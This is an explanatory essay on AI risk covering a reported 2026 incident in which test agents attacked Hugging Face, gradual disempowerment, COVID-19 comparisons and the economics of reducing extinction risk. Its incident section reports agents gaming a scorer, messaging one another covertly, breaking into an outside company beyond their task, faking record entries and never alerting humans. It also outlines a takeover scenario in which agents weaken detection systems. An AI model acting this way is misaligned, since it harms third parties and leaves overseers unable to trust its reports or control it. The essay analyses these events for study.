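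Some sceptics have made testable predictions. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecast that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. METR's estimate makes that forecast less likely but doesn't refute it. The post also forecast that nothing particularly scary would happen, which already looks doubtful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

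OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone on breaking into a practice program. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running at the same time, and found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

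The agents carried out the attack to get a better mark. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the test. They assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anybody.

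Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and carried on. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

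The agents also learned to fake parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small tests. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool the scorer, but people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did.

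OpenAI had already had a warning, an outage caused by heavy activity from its agents. It paused some tests in early July, fixed a weakness and restarted on July 7, but by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The attack faded on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at once for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

The investigation also showed how hard it is to use AI to oversee AI. Three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR describes its AI analysts as often unreliable and says it would have had trouble noticing if the model had misled it. Greenblatt estimates that the same model accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the rest.

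### What the agents were after

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to them, they could come to control the company and its future AI, which governments and armies might by then depend on. One reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that messaging, concealment and tampering were useful for that.

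The evidence fits the reader's explanation better, but that explanation isn't reassuring. The premise about instrumental goals only requires agents to want power as a means to other goals. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as also wanting shared infrastructure or login details. These agents had a limited goal but still looked for allies and access that nobody had given them.

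Nothing in the report shows that the agents had aims beyond the test and helping one another with it. They didn't cling to survival either. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs or make them fail, because the results would help the others. Many of them had concluded that their own chances were already ruined, and others needed a lot of persuading.

A project can outlast the agents working on it, though. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and much more time left. That second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. An aim could survive this way even if every agent ran only briefly.

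An AI with lasting aims of its own would have had a strong reason to hide from people, and these agents hardly tried to hide. This counts against such aims in July 2026, but we can infer little from it about later models. The test also encouraged bad behavior, since it called for hacking, included impossible tasks and let some agents run for days. An agent that books ships may have less occasion to behave badly.

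The investigators did not examine how training produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs rewarded such behavior. Without an answer, a company could close every gap the agents used and still train the same tendency into a more capable model.

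### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI breaking a rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need human labor, taxes and consent. Voting and boycotts help, but much of the pressure to serve people comes from this need, which goes unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

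In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labor. Companies make coffee for ordinary people because ordinary people have wages to spend on it. If AI does the work instead, people lose those wages, and companies have less reason to make things for them. In the milder version, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have little say in what the economy does. In the worst version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

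Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes has to keep them educated and productive. It also needs some of them as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have the same effect.

This creates a problem for Gates's proposal to tax robots and support displaced workers. The payments would protect people's incomes, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Each remedy of this kind shifts the burden to another institution that AI is also weakening.

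Oil states are imperfect evidence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. Voters could also use the power they have now to protect themselves before they lose their economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition will make this difficult. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from rivals.

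*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a weakness because mass unemployment could bring down governments or cut off the investment that pays for data centers. Either might stop AI from advancing long before people became irrelevant, leaving them in control.

### A government with one source of news

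Suppose a government buys a single AI system to read the world's news and brief its ministers. For the first year, analysts check the briefings and find them better than their own. The finance ministry then cuts most of the analysts, since it is hard to justify paying people who mostly confirm what the system wrote. Ten years later, hardly anyone in the government reads foreign newspapers for a living. A minister who doubts a briefing can ask the system for its sources, or ask another system that probably makes similar mistakes.

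This matters even if the system has no aims of its own. It leaves out thousands of events for each one it includes, and a minister can't ask about a strike she has never heard of. If her department also uses the system to draft policy, its advice will agree with the briefing. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to consult AI about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters could replace the minister, but her successor would get briefings from the same system.

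Each decision in this story is sensible when someone makes it, and nobody seizes power. The government could still switch the system off, but it would then know very little about the world until it had trained new analysts, so in a crisis it would probably leave the system on.

This danger looks fairly cheap to avoid. A state could employ a few hundred analysts at very little cost to phone people and investigate stories before seeing the system's answer. Keeping people in charge of a whole economy would cost far more, because companies would have to give up profits every year.

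Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring the loss of influence, such as by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI. A government could count how often its ministers overrule the system. But if the number fell, it would be hard to tell whether the briefings had improved or the ministers had stopped checking them.

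## Why commentators call the change larger than a pandemic

Some people who fear mass unemployment or a loss of control compare AI with COVID-19 to show how large a change they expect. Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur, is mainly thinking of jobs, while Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, fears that AI could kill many people in 2027.

### Shumer's essay

Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. In February 2026 he posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening", which spread far beyond the technology industry. Hindustan Times' *New York CEO's chilling warning goes viral* reported over 61 million views on X, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives more than 80 million.

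In the shorter version that Fortune printed, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer asks readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed a little odd. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. He thinks AI is at the same early stage of "something much, much bigger than Covid".

His evidence comes mostly from his own job. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find that the AI has written the app, clicked through it to test it and fixed what didn't work. He expects people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience soon, and cites AI developers who say it will take one to five years.

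In the essay, Shumer tells readers to pay for the best model, practice with it for an hour a day and build up savings. He also promises benefits, such as an excellent tutor for $20 a month, and says little about death or disaster. So when he calls AI bigger than COVID-19, he means it will change more people's working lives, and for longer.

### Jurkovic's letter and the 2023 statement

Jurkovic posted his letter on Thanksgiving, November 26, 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives the letter's title as "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". According to Webdunia's Hindi article *2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI*, he writes that people are losing control of AI and that AI systems hacked several companies in 2026. The damage so far has been mainly financial. He thinks 2027 could bring an event far more disruptive than COVID-19,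 possibly with many deaths.

He gives three ways this might happen. An AI could escape control and get into critical infrastructure, someone could use AI to make a biological weapon, or careless leaders could hand over their power to AI systems. He advises his family to keep two weeks of food and water at home, and cash in case online banking fails. Those supplies would help in a long power cut but be useless against human extinction, so his comparison with COVID-19 seems to include disasters that most people would survive.

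Jurkovic puts the chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 at 5% to 20%. That range includes lesser upheavals that wreck ordinary life as well as an AI takeover, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction. Some reports, including *AI Researcher Warns 2027 Could Be Worse Than Covid*, gave only the top of the range. He also thinks that, unless people deliberately slow the development of the most advanced AI, there is about an even chance that humanity will be destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030. Both estimates are his personal judgment.

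An older and more cautious statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and was covered in Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023). The signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called in a single sentence for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Extinction would be worse than COVID-19, but the statement includes no estimate of how likely it is and no claim that AI is a greater risk than pandemics in general.

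### How large COVID-19 was

The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. School closures peaked in April 2020, when about 1.6 billion students were out of their classrooms. World output fell by about 3% in 2020.

The world recovered quickly from much of the damage caused by COVID-19. The first vaccines arrived within a year of the outbreak, and world output grew by about 6% in 2021, passing its 2019 level. American unemployment jumped to nearly 15% in April 2020 but was below 4% by the end of 2021. The WHO ended the international emergency in May 2023, a little over three years after declaring it. But many children never made up the schooling they missed, and some people are still ill.

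A 3% fall in output is small compared with what some economists expect from general AI. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages fall by more than half even though output rises. Whether that would be a larger change than the pandemic depends on how one weighs lost wages against lost lives.

Shumer and Jurkovic give different reasons for the comparison. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

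1. AI changes every field at once.
2. The change doesn't fade as an epidemic does.
3. It comes too fast for people and institutions to adjust.
4. The worst outcome can't be undone.

Someone who accepts only the first two premises should expect AI to be like electricity, which changed life far more than COVID-19 did, but over decades. Shumer also needs the third, because he tells people to prepare now. Jurkovic's fears for humanity depend on the fourth.

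### Every field at once

Shumer calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work". Like Gates, he concludes that people who lose their jobs will have no unaffected field to move into.

John Coogan, who hosts a technology talk show, replies in *AI Is Not Covid* that people's exposure to AI is very uneven. Anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone. He agrees that AI will change software engineering permanently, but wonders what his friends in other jobs should do about it. Patients still want a human surgeon to operate, and parents aren't ready to leave their children with a robot. A comment below his article calls AI "reverse COVID", since people who work with their hands or face to face have the least to worry about.

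The pandemic also affected some workers more than others. Many waiters lost their jobs while accountants worked from home, whereas AI may threaten accountants' jobs more than waiters'. Shumer accepts that physical work and jobs requiring a license will take longer to change, though he thinks they will change eventually.

AI's abilities are also uneven within office work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up *AI #196* celebrates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but says AI is still remarkably bad at writing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and shop and dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It calls the gap between clean and messy tasks one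 of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

METR's paper introducing its time horizons had examined this gap. It listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as mistakes that can't be reversed, limited supplies and results that are hard to measure. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that messiness hinders AI more than it hinders people, but AI has been improving at about the same rate on messy tasks as on neat ones. If that continues, Shumer will be right that AI reaches every office job, but different jobs will change years apart.

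He could still be wrong about what happens to the workers. *Something Big Is Happening, And Something Big Is Missing* (2026) accepts his account of AI's abilities but objects that he counts the work AI takes away and ignores the growth in demand when something gets cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the time a lawyer spends on a contract from an hour to 15 minutes. Three-quarters of the lawyers lose that work if clients order the same number of contracts, and none do if clients order four times as many. Small businesses that now sign contracts without a lawyer might well start paying for one. But extra orders create work for lawyers only while each contract still needs some of a lawyer's time.

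### A change that doesn't fade

Coogan also objects to Shumer's comparison on mathematical grounds. People remember COVID-19 growing exponentially, but an epidemic follows a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and then levels off. In the simplest version, if *N* people have caught the disease so far and *K* is the most who ever could,

new infections per day = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

where *r* is the early growth rate. When 1% of those people have caught it, the disease spreads at 99% of the exponential rate. At 50% it spreads at half that rate, and close to 100% it nearly stops. The number of infections can't grow tenfold once a billion people have had the disease, because there are only about 8 billion people.

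Coogan thinks AI's ceiling could be much higher. He points out that humanity uses less than 1% of its energy on AI, and that the sun gives off roughly ten trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. But he expects the effects on ordinary life to come as a series of smaller logistic curves, with bottlenecks between them and time to adjust.

This is a good reason to doubt that change will keep accelerating, but it doesn't show that the change will fade. When an epidemic levels off, new infections fall and most people recover, whereas a technology levels off once everyone who wants it has it, and they keep using it. Mobile phones stopped spreading in rich countries years ago, and hardly anyone there has gone back to living without one.

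A lasting change can outweigh a much larger temporary one. American unemployment averaged 3.7% in 2019, 8.1% in 2020 and 5.3% in 2021. The extra unemployment in the two pandemic years was equivalent to a rate about six percentage points above 2019's for one year. If AI permanently raised unemployment by one point, it would match that total after six years and then exceed it, even if no single month were as bad as April 2020.

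Even if AI is here to stay, the harm it does to workers could fade, as it did after earlier waves of automation. Fairlie and Wu's findings suggest that American graduates are still finding work. Shumer's claim that AI will do more lasting damage to work than the pandemic therefore depends on his argument that this time there will be no other jobs for displaced workers to move into.

### Too fast to adjust

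The quickest reply to Shumer is that people choose technology but not viruses. Pavón writes in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that COVID-19 was "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability law. He also complains that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for slow change. They distinguish between inventing a better model, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Laboratories can release new models every few months, which is more often than a hospital can reorganize itself. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around small electric motors. Narayanan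 and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important even though they call it "normal". They compare it with electricity and the internet, both of which changed the world more than the pandemic did. They therefore disagree with Shumer much more about how soon the change will come than about how large it will be.

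One argument against Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI agents can use the software that firms already have. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to use electric motors, but an agent can use the same accounting program as the clerk it replaces. A firm that delays may also lose customers to one that doesn't. The evidence so far, including the small time savings in the Danish study, still mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

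In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer that borrows his title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) argue that AI puts people in control. Shumer writes that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future, but also that he builds whole apps by describing them in ordinary English. Chilson and Frazier think these claims conflict, because anyone with a smartphone can now do the same. They cite a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness, contact experts and get him the care he needed. They don't think AI is an epidemic to "hunker down and wait out", and they worry that frightening people will push lawmakers to restrict a useful tool.

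The two claims don't really conflict, since a few people can decide what a model is able to do while millions decide how to use it. Being free to use AI doesn't protect anyone from other people's use of it. An accountant can choose whether to buy it but can't stop her clients from buying it instead of hiring her. Chilson and Frazier are right that panic would do harm, but Shumer's main advice is to use AI more, which is close to theirs.

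Security is the clearest case of AI affecting people who never chose it. Hugging Face didn't agree to let OpenAI's agents into its systems. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that American security agencies and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft are urging a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography. He adds that AI will crack things in ways nobody has planned for, though he was still waiting for details. Even a bank that has never bought an AI product will need to replace its encryption if someone can break it.

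Security could change quickly even if employment changes slowly. An attacker needs one model and one weakness, whereas replacing a country's accountants requires thousands of firms to change how they work. So slow adoption is a better objection to Shumer than to Jurkovic, who worries about what a single system could do.

### Shumer's predictions after nine months

The longer version of Shumer's essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, uses METR's estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. From this, Shumer expected AI to work on its own for days within a year, weeks within two years and a month within three years.

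| Claim in February 2026 | Due | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models will be obsolete | February 2027 | Largely true already |
| Whatever AI can half do now, it will do almost perfectly | August 2026 | False for OpenAI's research tasks |
| AI could be capable of massive disruption | End of 2026 | True in some fields |
| AI will work on its own for days | February 2027 | True for some software tasks |
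| Other office workers will go through what programmers did | 2027 to 2031 | Too early to judge |

The first claim was easy to get right. Shumer recommended GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and by the end of November OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had reached Opus 5.5. But Mowshowitz found Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude.

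Shumer's second and boldest claim was that if AI "even kind of works" at a task today, people can be almost certain that it will do the task near perfectly in six months. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to complete more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, although their success rate had doubled since March. Most lawyers' and accountants' tasks may be easier than AI research, but they tend to be harder to check than code.

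Shumer's prediction about long tasks has been more accurate. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is already at least 16 hours, or two working days. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing software projects that would take people months or years, including a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). On these projects, the AI can test its own work and keep trying until it succeeds. Shumer's apps can be tested the same way, which may explain why he expected so much from AI in other kinds of work.

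A forecast of month-long tasks by early 2029 would fit METR's trend, which points to a date between 2027 and 2031, according to emptysqua.re. Such forecasts depend heavily on the pace, since the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing power. The doubling time has recently been about four months, so the slowdown hasn't clearly begun.

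The comparison with February 2020 has been least accurate about timing. By November 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than a million people and disrupted schools almost everywhere, whereas nine months after Shumer's essay, most people were still doing the same jobs in much the same way. Shumer acknowledged that the effects would take "some time to ripple through the economy", but that delay makes AI much less like a virus that changed the world in three weeks.

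### Damage that can't be undone

COVID-19 killed millions of people, but survivors could use what they had learned to develop vaccines and prepare for the next pandemic. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. If people permanently lost control over AI, they would no longer have the power to correct the mistake.

Of the disasters on Jurkovic's list, only an AI takeover or extinction clearly meets the fourth premise. An AI that shut down power stations could kill many people, but engineers would eventually restore power. A biological weapon made with AI's help could cause a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, in which case AI and pandemics would be parts of the same risk. Handing power to AI might be reversible at first but become harder to reverse each year, as with the government that has dismissed its analysts.

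Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone would let an AI take over. It would also need power, such as access to money, machines and weapons, and people can withhold that power no matter how clever the system is. They want governments to strengthen defenses that work against many kinds of attack. The July incident weakens their argument a little, because the agents got access that nobody had given them. But breaking into a company's computers is much easier than taking control of a country, and the attack ended within days.

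People might also get warnings from smaller accidents before a final one. This would make AI more like other dangerous technologies, which engineers have made safer by studying failures. But warnings help only if people respond to them well enough, and OpenAI's response to the outage its agents had caused didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

A 2027 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against Jurkovic's estimate, which puts the chance of one that year at 5% to 20%. If the chance is 20%, the year will still pass without a catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with almost every time if the chance is close to zero. A reader who began 2027 thinking these two estimates equally likely should therefore end it giving the 20% estimate a 44% chance of being right. For the 5% estimate, the reader's confidence would fall only from 50% to 49%.

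## Comparing the risk and the spending with COVID-19

Someone who doubts Jurkovic's odds may still think it worth paying to make a disaster less likely. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how much, starting from the pandemic. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to fight a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least that large a risk of catastrophe over the next decade, so Jones suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile.

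Jones admits that the analogy has many limitations, and he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is the share of people who died even though others stayed at home, whereas the AI figure is the risk before anyone acts to reduce it. To know what the 4% achieved, one would have to know how many more people would have died without it.

### The value of a statistical life

Jones's main calculation doesn't depend on the pandemic. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

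If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP.

By the same arithmetic, avoiding COVID-19 was worth $30,000 a person, about nine times what Americans gave up. That figure is too high because many victims were old and had fewer years to lose. In an earlier study, Jones and two colleagues assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and concluded that society would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic.

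The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do, so Jones built a model that includes how effectively spending reduces the risk.

### Jones's model of the best amount to spend

In the model, people can consume their income or use some of it to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if they consumed it. This gives the condition

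*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of GDP spent, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000 gives a *v* of about 180. If the risk is 1% and *η* is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

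The full model allows for diminishing returns to spending:

risk after spending = *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^(*sT*))

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives. *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

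| Change to the baseline | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| 20 years to prepare | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is lower when spending does little to reduce the risk, and also when it works so well that a small amount is enough. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best amount was zero in only 13% of runs.

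Jones's recommendations are lower than these averages. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he suggested spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In an August 2025 talk, he said that spending $100 billion a year was easy to justify.

### Counting all ten years of spending

The percentages in the table look too high by the model's own figures. In the model, a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. Removing the entire 0.5% removable risk is therefore worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, a reduction worth about 40% of one year's GDP.

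The mismatch seems to arise because the model treats the ten years of spending as one period but measures the value of life in single years. Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten. On that basis, the right amount to spend would be 15.8% for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. With the baseline inputs, the risk would have to exceed about 2.4% to justify any spending, so a 1% risk would justify none. Counting one future generation would lower that threshold to about 0.8%.

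Jones's smaller recommendations can still hold after this correction, because they need a much smaller reduction in risk to justify the spending. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years costs $1 trillion. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending has to save 100,000 American lives on average, which means lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points, from 1% to 0.97%. In Jones's baseline it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. But he chose that baseline to describe enormous sums, and the first $100 billion would presumably go to the most promising work. Nobody has measured how much any amount of spending lowers the risk, so that effect is at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

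The spending could also take the form of slower AI development rather than payments to researchers, just as most of what Americans "spent" on COVID-19 was activity they gave up. Jones told Gilson that each laboratory has a reason not to slow down, since its rivals will race anyway and it may think it is safer than they are. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### How much risk growth is worth

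Slowing AI down would delay its benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept to get them. Suppose that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as people started using it. Going ahead is worthwhile if

(1 − *δ*) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

where *δ* is the chance of extinction. The table gives the largest acceptable risk. Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

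| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they already are. With a risk aversion of 2, welfare has a ceiling. If *c* is consumption and today's level is 1, Jones's figures give

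welfare = 7 − 1/*c*

so people have a welfare of 6 today and could never have more than 7. Unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, which would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. Ordinary growth would bring people part of the way to the ceiling anyway, and this halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

Longer lives change the answer because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. In the last column, AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Putting more weight on the future strengthens this effect. With a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited wealth, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if mortality halves, since future people would live longer too.

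Those last figures depend on the contestable assumption that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people's instincts differ, and after the smaller disaster there would be survivors to rebuild. His calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which could bring the same cures a few years later at a lower risk.

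In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only people who are already alive, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. An obvious weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient consents to the operation and risks only her own life.

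Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a decision maker acting for humanity, with realistic risk aversion, would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. If the risk couldn't be eliminated, the decision maker might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. That preference reverses only if welfare has no upper limit, and even then the decision maker would pay a lot for safety.

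Growiec and Prettner also argue that the fastest growth and the greatest danger occur together. People slow the economy down as long as they make the important decisions, so explosive growth requires AI to take over those decisions. Jones's models have one moment of danger, whereas theirs include AI that starts out with good goals and later can't be corrected.

### Four guesses multiplied together

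Growiec and Prettner split the probability of disaster into four parts. If *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ that it then takes over, *p*₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare, and *p*₄ that people can't correct goals that were good at first, then

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives about 19%. Setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 19.5%. Someone who believes the first set thinks AI may never arrive, while someone who believes the second set is sure it will but expects people to stay in charge. They should support different policies even though their totals are almost the same.

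In this formula, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals always ends in disaster. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that economic work of this kind, including Jones's, assumes such an AI would harm people. Readers who doubt that assumption would need to add a fifth probability to the formula, the chance that such a takeover ends in disaster.

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four parts. Experts have mostly given a single figure for the whole, and their figures range from about 0% to almost 100%.

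### What the experts say

The philosopher Toby Ord published some of the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. By his estimates, AI is a thousand times as likely as a natural pandemic to cause such a catastrophe. That ratio doesn't apply to disasters that kill a few million people, as COVID-19 did, because his estimates cover only existential catastrophes.

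Ord's figures are one person's judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. Participants exchanged arguments and could win prizes for persuading one another, but the two groups' forecasts remained far apart.

| Who | What they estimated | From AI | From engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe in the next century | 10% | 3.3% |
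| Experts in the tournament (median) | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% |
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 5% or 10% | Not asked |
| Metaculus users (mean, March 2026) | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% | Not given here |

The third column greatly affects the answer to Jones's question. If the researchers are right and the danger is about ten years away, the optimal spending in the corrected model is 8% to 16% of GDP each year. If the superforecasters are right, it is zero with the baseline inputs, even when the model counts one future generation. But neither group gave a ten-year estimate. A 5% risk spread over a century or more may be well under 1% in the next decade.

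The wording of the questions also affects the answers. The survey of AI researchers drew on more than 2,500 people who had published in leading outlets. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10% when the question specified that people would first lose control of the AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves.

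Estimates of the risk from AI also depend on who is asked. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study the danger, while AI researchers who think the idea is absurd may not bother to answer a survey. Growiec and Prettner cite evidence that part of the disagreement comes from how familiar experts are with the arguments about AI safety. Researchers who are excellent at building models may not have thought much about who would control them.

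Superforecasters have the best records on questions about the next year or so, which is some reason to trust them. But nobody can build a record of predicting human extinction, because it would happen only once and leave nobody to score the forecasts. An insurer, by contrast, can check its estimate of house fires against thousands of houses. Metaculus users also have little incentive to predict extinction, since their points won't matter if it happens.

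### Whether a low probability is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can be based on past frequencies, as with house fires, or on a well-tested theory, as with the orbit of an asteroid. Neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so the percentages are personal judgments that look more precise than they are.

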